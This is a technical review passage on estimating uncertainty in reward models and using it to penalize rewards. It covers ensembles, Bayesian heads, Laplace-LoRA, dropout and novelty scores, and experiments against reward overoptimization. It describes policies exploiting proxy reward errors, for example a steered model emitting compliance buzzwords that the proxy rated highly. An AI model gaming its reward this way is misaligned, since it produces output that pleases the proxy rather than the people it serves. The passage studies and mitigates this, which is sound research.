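Ensemble members usually train on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In a finetune ensemble, all members start from the same pretrained language model, and the seed changes only the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training data. Some developers also give each member its own random resample of the comparisons. The members should agree where the comparisons determine the scores and differ elsewhere.

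Eisenstein and colleagues also built pretrain ensembles, whose members start from separately pretrained models. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. A pretrain ensemble takes one reward model from each of the five copies, and a finetune ensemble takes all five from one copy.

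Both kinds of ensemble multiply the compute needed to train the reward model, and pretrain ensembles also multiply the far larger amount needed for pretraining. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) add in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that holding several reward models in memory can force a developer to use smaller ones, which are easier to overoptimize.

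An ensemble's spread does not reflect mistakes that all members share, and it has no guaranteed relation to the true posterior. It measures how much the result of training depends on the random seed. This is a reasonable proxy for missing data, but it also depends on the optimizer and the length of training.

### Many heads or adapters on one backbone

An ensemble takes less compute if its members share most of the network. The shared part, called the backbone, turns a prompt and response into a vector of features, and several small output networks, called heads, each turn those features into a score. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. Each head has its own Bradley-Terry loss plus a term that pulls its weights towards their random starting values. If the comparisons leave some weight undetermined, it stays near its starting value, which differs from head to head,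 so the heads disagree about responses whose scores depend on it. Scoring a response takes one pass through the backbone and 20 small calculations. But if the backbone gives a good and a bad response nearly the same features, every head scores them alike, and the spread between heads doesn't reveal the problem.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ throughout the network. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The corrections often have less than 1% as many parameters as the model, so eight of them, as in *RewardUQ*, take little memory. They save less computation when scoring, because the adapters change the activations in every layer and each member needs its own pass through the network.

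Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that plain LoRA ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates. They suspect that the members are too alike, since each learns only a small change to the same model. To make the members more diverse, they stack all N members' A matrices vertically and reward a high rank. If every A has rank r, the stack has rank r when the members are identical and Nr when they are independent. Rank is computationally hard to maximize directly, so they instead maximize the sum of the stack's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If all the members' singular values are equal, this ratio is √r for identical members and √(Nr) for mutually orthogonal ones, so it is about 2.2 times as large for five orthogonal members as for five identical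 ones.

The resulting spread is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the added term makes the weights different, but adapters with different weights can still give similar scores. Second, the likelihood term depends only on the members' average score. If one member's scores on the training comparisons rise and another's fall by the same amount, the fit to the data is unchanged. The comparisons therefore do not directly limit how much the members disagree, which depends on initialization, training time and the strength of the diversity term. *RewardUQ* avoids this second problem by training each member on its own loss.

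### A Bayesian linear head

In most reward models, the backbone produces a feature vector z, and the output layer takes its dot product with a weight vector θ to give the reward θᵀz. If the backbone is fixed, fitting θ to preference data is logistic regression, and a classical approximation gives the posterior over θ.

Start with a Gaussian prior on θ, with mean zero and variance 1/ρ in every direction. For each comparison, let d = z⁺ − z⁻ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The loss −log σ(θᵀd) has second derivative w ddᵀ, where w = p(1 − p) and p = σ(θᵀd) is the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. Adding these up over all comparisons, together with the prior's contribution, gives the Hessian

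H = Σ w ddᵀ + ρI.

H describes how sharply the log posterior curves around its peak. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with the Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature, and that Gaussian's covariance is H⁻¹. The reward of a new response with features z then has mean θᵀz, with θ at the peak, and standard deviation

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Suppose there are two features, length and detail, each measured from its average, and ρ = 1. In each of 500 comparisons, one response is one unit longer and one unit more detailed than the other. Raters choose the longer, more detailed response about 73% of the time. The fitted weights are 0.5 for each feature, because the comparisons can't separate the two effects and the prior splits their combined weight evenly. Every comparison has w = 0.197, so H has 99.3 on its diagonal and 98.3 off it. The curvature is 197.6 in the direction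 (1, 1), where length and detail rise together. In the direction (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls, the curvature is 1, all from the prior.

| | Familiar response | Unfamiliar response |
|---|---|---|
| Features (length, detail) | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Estimated reward | 1 | 1 |
| u before any data | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| u after 500 comparisons | 0.10 | 2.83 |
| u after 20 more, with length and detail opposed | 0.10 | 0.86 |

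The two responses have the same estimated reward, but with a penalty weight of 1 their lower confidence bounds are 0.90 and −1.83. The first 500 comparisons hardly reduce the uncertainty about the long response with little detail. Adding 20 comparisons in which the longer response is less detailed, with raters evenly split, reduces it by more than two thirds, as should happen with epistemic uncertainty.

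H depends on the raters' choices only through w. If all 500 raters favored length out of habit and not because longer answers were better, u for the familiar response would still be 0.10. The formula also assumes that the true reward is linear in the backbone's features, so it leaves out any error in the features.

A feature that every response shares can hide differences in uncertainty. Suppose a third feature always equals 1. It cancels from every d, so the comparisons give no information about its weight, and the prior's uncertainty about that weight adds 1 to every u². The two values of u become 1.00 and 3.00, which makes the unfamiliar response only 3 times as uncertain as the familiar one instead of 28 times. The added uncertainty is about the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores, and centering the features on the reference model's responses to the same prompt removes it.

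Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, explain why H is usually computed only for the last layer. H has a row and a column for every parameter, and computing it takes a full pass over the preference data. Their final layer has about 512 parameters, so H has about 262,000 entries. For all 70 million parameters of the model they used, Pythia-70M, it would have 4.9 quadrillion entries, or about 20 petabytes in four-byte numbers. They use the uncertainty estimate to choose which pairs to show raters next, but it can also be used to penalize rewards.

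*RewardUQ* simplifies further by setting every w to 1, because the true weights change whenever θ does, and recomputing H for each new batch of labels takes a lot of computation. Since w is never above 0.25, this gives each comparison at least four times its true weight. Where the data dominate the prior, u shrinks by at least half. In the example, u falls from 0.10 to 0.045 for the familiar response and stays at 2.83 for the unfamiliar one.

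### The lightweight estimate

Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula that applies to any finished reward model. With e for the last-layer features, their uncertainty is

U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = κI + Σ eeᵀ.

The sum runs over the chosen and the rejected response of every comparison, κ is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b depends on the data and the desired confidence level. The developer computes M⁻¹ once. After that, each response requires on the order of n² operations for n features, or about 17 million for n = 4,096, far fewer than the network uses to produce the features.

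They focus on the last layer because its weights depend entirely on the preference data, whereas the backbone is pretrained on enormous text collections and its features generalize widely. They cite experiments in which a network became much less prone to follow a misleading pattern after only its last layer was retrained on a small dataset without that pattern. They also prove that, with high probability, the reward model's error on a response is at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and dropping the constant is safe for ranking responses only if it is the same for all of them.

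M adds up the features of single responses, while H adds up differences within pairs, so they can give very different uncertainties. Suppose 500 comparisons all pit a response with features (1, 1) against one with features (0, 1). The second feature never differs within a pair, so the raters' choices contain no information about its weight. For a new response with features (0, 3), the Bayesian linear head with ρ = 1 gives u = 3, the same as before any data. Zhang and colleagues' formula with κ = b = 1 gives 0.13, because the second feature appeared a thousand times. M therefore measures how common features were in the training responses, whether or not any comparison tested their effect on the reward.

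### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues extend the Bayesian calculation from the last layer to the LoRA weights. After ordinary training, they compute an approximate Gaussian posterior over those weights, with covariance Σ equal to the inverse Hessian. They then treat the network as linear near the trained weights, which gives the score a variance of

g(y)ᵀ Σ g(y),

where g(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the LoRA weights. For a linear head that gradient is just z, which gives back the formula above. They note that this linear version usually predicts better than drawing random weights from the approximate posterior and running the network with each draw.

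The developer trains one reward model, but each new response needs a gradient calculation as well as a score. The uncertainty covers changes throughout the network, but only those the adapters can make, because the method treats the pretrained weights as exact. The Gaussian also describes only the neighbourhood of one trained solution, while separately trained ensemble members can reach quite different solutions that fit the data equally well.

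Yang and colleagues also apply the method to each member of an ensemble of n models. They treat the members' errors as independent and give the average score a variance of (1/n²) Σ Λᵢ, where Λᵢ is member i's own variance. This leaves out disagreement between members. When two members score a response 0 and 8, each with a variance of 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.71. If either member might be the right one, the variance is instead the average of the Λᵢ plus the variance of the scores, and the standard deviation is 4.1.

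### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on during scoring, so repeated runs on the same response give different scores, and the spread of those scores is the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* applies this without a separate reward model, using a language model trained on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). The implied reward for a response y is proportional to log(π(y)/p0(y)), up to a constant for each prompt, where π is the language model after DPO and p0 is the reference model. A dropout layer just before the output layer, with 20 random patterns, gives 20 values of this reward. Only the last layer has to run 20 times, though the calculation also needs p0(y).

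The spread is easiest to interpret for a linear reward head. If dropout removes each feature with probability c and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the score is

(c/(1 − c)) Σ θᵢ² zᵢ².

The preference data affect the dropout spread only through the fitted weights. In the two-feature example, dropout at a rate of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 0.24 for the familiar response and 0.53 for the unfamiliar one. The Bayesian formula gives 0.10 and 2.83. The extra 20 comparisons leave the fitted weights the same, so they don't change the dropout spread. Reducing the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the variance by 11, even though the evidence is the same. For this simple head, dropout mostly measures how much the score depends on a few large terms.

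In the DPO version, the log ratio is a sum over the tokens of the response, so its spread tends to grow with length. A penalty on that spread would favor short responses even if their rewards were no more certain.

### Models that predict their own variance

A reward model can output a mean r(y) and a standard deviation s(y), and treat each response's reward as a Gaussian draw. The probability that a rater prefers one response to another is then the usual sigmoid of the reward difference, averaged over the noise, which pulls it towards 50%. If both rewards have s = 2, a response whose mean reward is two points higher wins about 73% of the time instead of 88%.

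Training therefore raises s(y) where raters' choices look less consistent than the means would predict. This is aleatoric uncertainty, so more labels of the same kind would make the estimate of s more accurate without making s smaller. For a response unlike the training data, no label has pushed s up or down, so the network may well output a small value. A penalty on s can thus lower the score of a response that raters reliably disagree about and fail to lower the score of one that no rater has judged. In an ensemble of such models, the spread of the means measures epistemic uncertainty and the average of s² measures aleatoric uncertainty.

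In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model that reads some example preferences before judging a pair, then outputs a utility and a confidence score for each response. The utilities set the mean of a Beta distribution over the probability that a rater prefers the first response, and the confidence scores set its concentration. They prove that the loss for a single pair is lowest at a concentration that depends only on the prior and the weight on the prior term, and that weight falls as the number of examples rises. With a uniform prior and a base weight of 1, the best concentration for every pair is 3 after one example and 18 after sixteen. A network that reached this optimum would be equally confident about familiar and strange responses, so its confidence scores would not measure epistemic uncertainty.

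### Novelty instead of uncertainty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unusual a response is and use no preference labels at all. They adapt a technique from reinforcement learning in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching states where a small network predicts badly, since poor predictions suggest that the agent hasn't been there before. They turn the bonus into a penalty. They take the features from one of the reward model's internal layers, and train a smaller network to reproduce them on ordinary responses drawn from the reference model. For a new response y, the novelty score is the squared distance between the two networks' outputs,

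‖P(y) − T(y)‖²,

where T(y) is the reward model's feature vector and P(y) the small network's prediction. Scoring a response adds work on the same order as computing its reward. Because the score isn't in units of reward, they rescale both to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a separate set of responses before combining them.

The small network must reproduce the features well, but the uncertainty estimate can get worse if it reproduces them too accurately. Yu and colleagues tried six designs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, returning the best of 512 responses. The two largest networks reproduced the features most accurately, with an error of 0.127 against 0.242 to 0.281 for the four lighter ones. But their final accuracies were lower, at 80.2% and 78.4% against 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a network able to reproduce even unusual features can no longer be used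 to detect them. Predicting the features of a randomly initialized network also did worse, with 74.9% against 81.0% at the same penalty weight.

A response's novelty doesn't always match the uncertainty about its reward. The reward can be obvious even when the response is unusual, and typical responses may share a flaw that the reward model mistakenly favors. The score also compares a response with the reference model's usual output, which may differ from the responses that the raters judged. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a wordy, incorrect solution received a large penalty, which they attribute to its missing the required answer format. The penalty was appropriate there, but a correct solution in an unusual format would also have received it.

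### How *RewardUQ* compared four of them

*RewardUQ* tested the head ensemble, the LoRA ensemble, the DPO version of Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear head under one procedure. It used two model families: Qwen 3, general language models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of the same models up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods stopped at 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required. The researchers chose settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs, and repeated the training on two other datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They evaluated everything on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models covering chat, safety and reasoning.

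Each method gives an interval around every reward, and *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses in a pair do not overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and incorrectly, and CT and CF the numbers of confident predictions among them. The ranking score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

The ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly. If it is confident about 40 of the correct rankings and 2 of the mistakes, it scores 0.42. A model with the same rankings that is confident about all of them scores 0.40. So a high ranking score mostly reflects accuracy, unless the uncertainty separates right from wrong predictions very well.

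The other two measures test calibration. The expected calibration error sorts predicted preference probabilities into bins and averages the gap between the predicted and observed frequency in each bin. The expected bound calibration error does the same for the ends of the intervals, but counts only violations, such as a lower bound of 70% when the observed frequency is 60%. Very wide intervals pass this test automatically, which is one reason to report it together with the ranking score.

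The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but lost to the head ensemble on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods with a fixed backbone did much better when the backbone was a Skywork reward model. With plain Qwen 3, they fell behind the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adjust the network itself. This fits the formulas, since a head can only be as informative as its features. Most earlier papers started from general language models, which *RewardUQ* concludes probably hurt their performance.

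The ranking score improved with model size, but by less and less. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence in larger models, and reports that confident mistakes decreased more slowly than confident correct predictions increased. This explanation is an interpretation of the ranking scores, and the calibration plots don't clearly support it. In those plots, the predictions of the 0.6-billion-parameter models cluster around 50%, and the smaller models are slightly overconfident when their predictions move away from 50%. Calibration error was generally below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04, with the sharp exception of the head ensemble on the plain 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

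### Calibration on the responses that steering selects

*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the noise of fine-tuning, so its calibration figures describe fixed benchmark pairs. Steering picks the candidates with the highest scores, and an estimate that is well calibrated on average can be badly wrong on those candidates.

Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, which the model estimates correctly for 99% of responses. The other 1% contain a trick that adds 4 points to the score without changing the estimated uncertainty. Intervals of two standard deviations then contain the true reward 94.5% of the time, against 95.4% without the trick, a difference that few calibration tests would detect. But among 100 candidates, at least one has the trick 63%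 of the time, and it usually has the highest score. Subtracting the estimated uncertainty doesn't change the ranking, because the estimate is the same for every response. More generally, ranking by a penalized score favors responses whose uncertainty is underestimated as well as those whose reward is overestimated.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models with similar average accuracy often chose different responses. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy, 65.8% for the smallest size and 71.4% for the largest, with standard deviations below one percentage point. Yet on both summaries and helpfulness dialogues, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time, at every size. When one model picked the best of n responses, models finetuned from the same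 pretrained copy rated its choice much higher than models finetuned from other copies did. Larger reward models did not eliminate this difference. The spread of a finetune ensemble is therefore too small on the responses that selection favors. During reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between the models' scores fell further, most when the KL penalty was weak. Disagreement therefore rises as steering moves away from the reference model, which a useful uncertainty estimate requires.

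Zhang and colleagues tested their own estimate more directly, in a synthetic experiment with known gold rewards. The estimate tracked the gap between the gold and proxy rewards and signalled overoptimization. An estimate can do this just by rising with the average error during training, but to help choose among candidates for a single prompt, it has to be larger for the responses the proxy overrates than for the good ones.

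## Experiments with penalized rewards

A developer can test a penalty directly by steering a model with the penalized score and measuring the quality of the responses, but the results are easy to misread. An ensemble's mean is usually more accurate than a single member's score, so a penalized ensemble can beat a single reward model even if the penalty does nothing. If the experimenters choose the penalty weight λ using the final results, those results overstate the method's benefit. The judge of quality may also make the same mistakes as the reward model.

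### Five proxies and a gold model

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in 2023. They steered a model with 1.4 billion parameters from the open Pythia family, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 instructions with example answers. This model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, picked the better one. Its choices were the training labels for five proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, which differed only in their random seeds. In a second version of the data, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The proxies were right on 60% to 75% of held-out pairs.

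They then drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and reused them to estimate the results for every smaller n. When N responses are sorted by proxy score from lowest to highest, the i-th response has the highest proxy score in a fraction C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n) of all groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward of best-of-n.

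The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy, by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. These percentages aren't comparable with those of other studies, because a percentage gain in a Bradley-Terry score depends on where the zero is set. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the plain mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. The results also held with 35% noise. Ensembles of four and five performed about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

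The noise-free runs are a weak test of protection against overoptimization, because Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n without noise, even at the largest n they could run. The noise is also artificial. Human raters disagree most about close pairs, but a randomly flipped label can contradict the gold model even when one response is far better. All five proxies trained on the same flipped labels, so their disagreement reflects only the random seeds.

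The proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer therefore couldn't have found the safest proxy by comparing losses on held-out pairs, so the single-proxy baseline, which averages over the five proxies, is a reasonable estimate of what a developer with one reward model would get.

### How much of the gain comes from averaging

Averaging alone could produce a 30% gain. Suppose the gold rewards have variance 1 and each proxy's errors also have variance 1, independent between proxies. For Gaussian values, the expected gold reward of best-of-n is proportional to the correlation between the score and the gold reward. This correlation is 1/√2 = 0.71 for one proxy and 1/√1.2 = 0.91 for the mean of five, so the gold reward rises by 29% without any penalty. Errors shared between proxies would reduce the gain.

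Coste and colleagues also measured how often each ensemble's final response had a higher gold score than a single proxy's response to the same prompt. The table shows these win rates for the runs with 25% label noise. The variance penalty uses λ = 0.5. The last column is the mean's win rate minus 50%, divided by the penalized score's win rate minus 50%.

| Method and proxy size | Mean | Mean with variance penalty | Share of the lead due to averaging |
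|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 68% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 95% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% | 9% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% | 47% |

In best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the lead over a single proxy at every proxy size. For 44-million-parameter proxies, the minimum won 58.3% of the time, about the same as the variance penalty. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error on a win rate near 58% can reach 1.6 points, so these runs barely distinguish averaging, the minimum and the variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also found little difference between ways of combining the scores. The penalty contributed more in reinforcement learning, though win rates there varied by about 3.5 points depending on which single proxy was used for comparison.

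The win rates seem to conflict with the curves, which show overoptimization under noise for the mean but not for the penalized scores. Both results can hold because a win rate ignores the margin of each win. If the penalty mainly prevents a few very bad responses, it can raise the average gold reward without winning many more prompts. That would fit the penalty's purpose, though these figures can't confirm it.

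### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to maximize the score minus a KL term with coefficient 1/β. Coste and colleagues ran proximal policy optimization (PPO) for 3,000 steps. With no KL term, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. With a coefficient of 0.01 (β = 100), both prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 (β = 5) to stop the decline, and this larger penalty made its final gold reward much lower.

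With noisy labels, the single proxy reached its best final gold reward at a coefficient of 0.01, although it overoptimized at that setting. The mean did best at 0.1, and both conservative scores did best at 0.01. The conservative scores remained stable in a longer run of 10,000 steps.

Coste and colleagues estimated the KL divergence in these runs as half the average of (log(q(y)/p0(y)))², where q is the trained model, and cut the plots off at 150. The average of a quantity is never larger than the square root of its average square, so if the formula applies to whole responses, a value of 150 means a true KL divergence of at most √300, or about 17 nats. That is about twice the KL divergence of the largest best-of-n runs, although the plotted value is about eighteen times as large.

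During training on the ensemble's mean score, the variance among the proxies almost tripled without label noise and grew by a factor of about 2.5 with it. Under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1, the variance in the noisy case grew by only about 20%. So the penalty kept the model among responses that the proxies scored alike, which averaging would not do directly.

Zhang and colleagues tested a penalty on the whole distribution instead of on each response. They compare the steered model with a set of acceptable responses, such as good answers from annotators or the reference model's own output. Let g be the difference between the two sets' average last-layer features. The worst reward weights within the confidence region then change a response's score from r(y) to

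r(y) − b e(y)ᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where e(y) is the response's feature vector, M adds up the training features as before and b sets the width of the region. Averaged over the steered model's output, relative to the acceptable responses, the penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). It depends only on how far the average features have moved. If half the responses have a feature value of 1, the other half −1, and the acceptable responses average 0, the total penalty is zero, whereas a penalty on each response would punish them all. A response whose features lie on the opposite side from the overall shift even gets a bonus.

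They prove that this objective is less pessimistic than penalizing each response individually. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on Reddit summaries, they report that it outperformed plain PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties, including in human-assisted evaluations. These experiments tested retraining, but the objective has the same reward and KL terms as the tilt.

### One reward model with a penalty

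In 2024, Yang and colleagues applied the penalty to a single reward model, which rules out averaging as an explanation. They used Laplace-LoRA, which leaves the reward model's score unchanged and supplies a variance alongside it, so any difference between the penalized and unpenalized versions must come from the penalty. Their setup closely followed that of Coste and colleagues, with the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to steer, the same 7-billion-parameter gold model, and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The proxy came from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The 44-million-parameter proxies came from the same model, with the layer that predicts words removed.

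The gold reward of responses selected with the unpenalized proxy began to fall at large n, and the penalty improved it considerably. The penalty on the selected responses also grew with n, as expected if selecting from more responses favors those with uncertain scores. The standard-deviation and variance penalties performed about equally well, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, especially at smaller n. Yang and colleagues plot these results for a range of penalty weights, and the size of the improvement depends on the weight.

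Averaging an ensemble of proxies without any penalty did much better than using the single proxy, and adding the Laplace penalty improved the results further. Penalty weights for the ensemble and the single model aren't equivalent, because the ensemble formula treats the members' errors as independent. With five equally uncertain members, the same weight gives a standard-deviation penalty 45% as large as for one model, and a variance penalty 20% as large.

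Yang and colleagues conclude that the method also works in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n. They do give an example of a proxy failing in reinforcement learning. After long training without a penalty, the steered model answered a question about a charitable company with a long string of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The proxy scored this text 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

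Shun Zhang and co-authors tested lighter ensembles. In best-of-n, ensembles of LoRA adapters helped about as much as ensembles of whole models, but ensembles that varied only the last layer helped little.

### Raters who differ

Real preference data contain more structured noise than random flips. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let each rater's reliability depend on known characteristics x, such as demographic information. A rater prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability

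σ(s(x)(r(y₁) − r(y₂))),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The scale s(x) is large for raters who reliably pick the better response, near zero for those who choose almost at random, and negative for those who tend to pick the worse one. If two responses differ by one point, a rater with s = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a rater with s = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. In the Hessian for the reward weights, the first rater's choice counts about seven times as much as the second's. A rater with s = −2 is as informative as one with s = 2, provided that the fitted model has the sign right.

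The reward and the scale have to be learned together. The loss is convex in each when the other is fixed, but not in both jointly, so Liu and colleagues alternate gradient steps on the two. They then derive a confidence interval for each response's reward and return the candidate with the highest lower bound. For a 95% interval, the lower bound is μ − 1.96σ, so the developer's choice of confidence level determines λ.

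They report that this pessimistic best-of-n can improve on ordinary best-of-n in various settings. Both versions rank candidates with the same fitted reward, so any difference between them does not come from averaging. But the interval covers only the error from a finite number of comparisons. As data accumulate, it narrows towards zero and the ranking approaches that of the point estimate, even if the reward model's features leave out something raters care about.

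Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, also treat human preferences as partly random. Their reward model captures aleatoric uncertainty by outputting a distribution over several attributes of human preference, and they measure epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of such models. They report strong results on RewardBench and find that rewards with lower uncertainty are far more reliable and lead to better-aligned models.

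The RewardBench results measure the reward model's accuracy and are not evidence for or against a penalty. The difference between low-uncertainty and high-uncertainty rewards is more relevant. Averaging doesn't explain it, but easy cases might, because the ensemble members tend to agree and be right when one response is plainly better than another. Telling apart the top-scoring candidates for a single prompt is much harder.

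### Novelty penalties on problems with known answers

In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested their novelty penalty on problems with a correct answer. They drew up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the network that measures novelty on at most 5,000 of the language model's own solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The other two test sets therefore differed from the network's training data. MATH-500 contains much harder maths, and BigBench-Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks from outside maths.

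The table gives accuracy at n = 512, with the highest accuracy at any n in brackets. "Penalty alone" means returning the least novel response and ignoring the reward.

| Test set | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 80.3% (81.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 22.1% (22.9%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

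On GSM8K, the penalized score was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the reward alone at n = 512. Yu and colleagues report a relative improvement of 15.5%, but they compare the penalized score's best accuracy with the reward's accuracy at n = 512. Comparing both at n = 512 gives 13.4%. They also say that their method's accuracy rises steadily with n, but their reported accuracy peaks at 82.6% and ends at 81.1%.

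This experiment uses no ensemble, so averaging cannot explain the gain. Adding the reward to the penalty improved results by less than one point on GSM8K and made them worse on the two unfamiliar test sets.

Their λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, since they describe λ = 1 as using the penalty alone. If the combined score is (1 − w) × reward − w × novelty, it ranks candidates in the same order as reward − w/(1 − w) × novelty. The table converts their weights to the λ used here and gives GSM8K accuracy at n = 512. The last column uses a novelty score based on a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's features.

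| Mixing weight w | Equivalent λ | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | penalty alone | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Both scores have unit variance before mixing, so at the best weight the novelty score has four times the influence of the reward. The mixture therefore ranks samples mainly by familiarity, with the reward as a minor adjustment.

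### Why the penalty did best alone

At n = 1 all the methods return the same single response, so the reference model's accuracy can't be higher than the lowest peak accuracy in the table, apart from sampling noise. On BigBench-Hard that limit is about 17%, and the penalty alone reached 22%. The novelty score must therefore contain information about which responses are correct, because a penalty that only kept the steered model close to the reference model could not have raised accuracy.

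Much of that information may be about format. The prompt in Yu and colleagues' examples tells the model to end with its numerical answer in a fixed form. In one example, a response with a high reward misread a problem about counting birds, gave an average of 64.29 instead of 40, and omitted the required final line. The correct response followed the format but had a low reward. Yu and colleagues explain that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, and the penalty at least removes those in the wrong format. The 1.7% accuracy on BigBench-Hard suggests the same thing. Many of its tasks offer only a few possible answers, so guessing would score much higher. The highest-reward responses probably often lacked an answer the grading could recognize.

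Yu and colleagues' own explanation is that, on problems much harder than its training data, the reward model's scores mostly reflect its mistaken associations, so familiar-looking responses are safer. Both explanations may be right, since the verbose responses that the reward model overrates may also be the ones that ignore the format. A test that accepted correct answers in any format would show how much of the gain remains when format doesn't count.

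The BigBench-Hard result also shows a limit of subtracting uncertainty. A σ shared by all the responses cancels, so subtracting it doesn't reduce the reward's influence, even when the reward is useless for the whole prompt. Shrinking all the scores towards their average would reduce it, because the differences between them would vanish. In these experiments the penalty helped only to the extent that its ranking outweighed the reward's, and the best setting varied by dataset, from λ = 4 on GSM8K to ignoring the reward altogether on BigBench-Hard.

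The random-feature results show that not every measure of unusualness is enough. As the weight on the random features rose from 0 to 1, the highest accuracy at any n fell from 78.9% to 77.0%. At n = 512, the random features recovered less than four points of accuracy, while the reward-model features recovered nearly ten. Yu and colleagues conclude that the features must carry meaning related to the task. For a lower confidence bound, this means the spread has to be large in the same directions in which the reward model errs. The reward model's own features are a natural place to look for those directions, since its score depends on them.

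A smaller test, on 100 problems with 100 responses each, varied how many of the reward model's layers supplied the features. Final accuracy rose from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten, but with only 100 problems, each figure has a sampling error of about four points.

### How the experimenters chose the penalty weight

Coste and colleagues show results for λ = 0.5 because it performed best, and report that most reasonable values worked, with or without label noise. Yang and colleagues plot a range of weights. Yu and colleagues tried six weights on GSM8K, the dataset they also used for their main result. Their appendix gives the weight as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the table of settings. Only 0.8 fits the reported 81.1%, since 0.2 gave 72.5%.

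In all these studies, the experimenters could check each weight against a gold reward or the correct answers. A developer with neither would have to collect human judgements of steered responses at several values of λ, or fix a confidence level in advance, as Liu and colleagues do.

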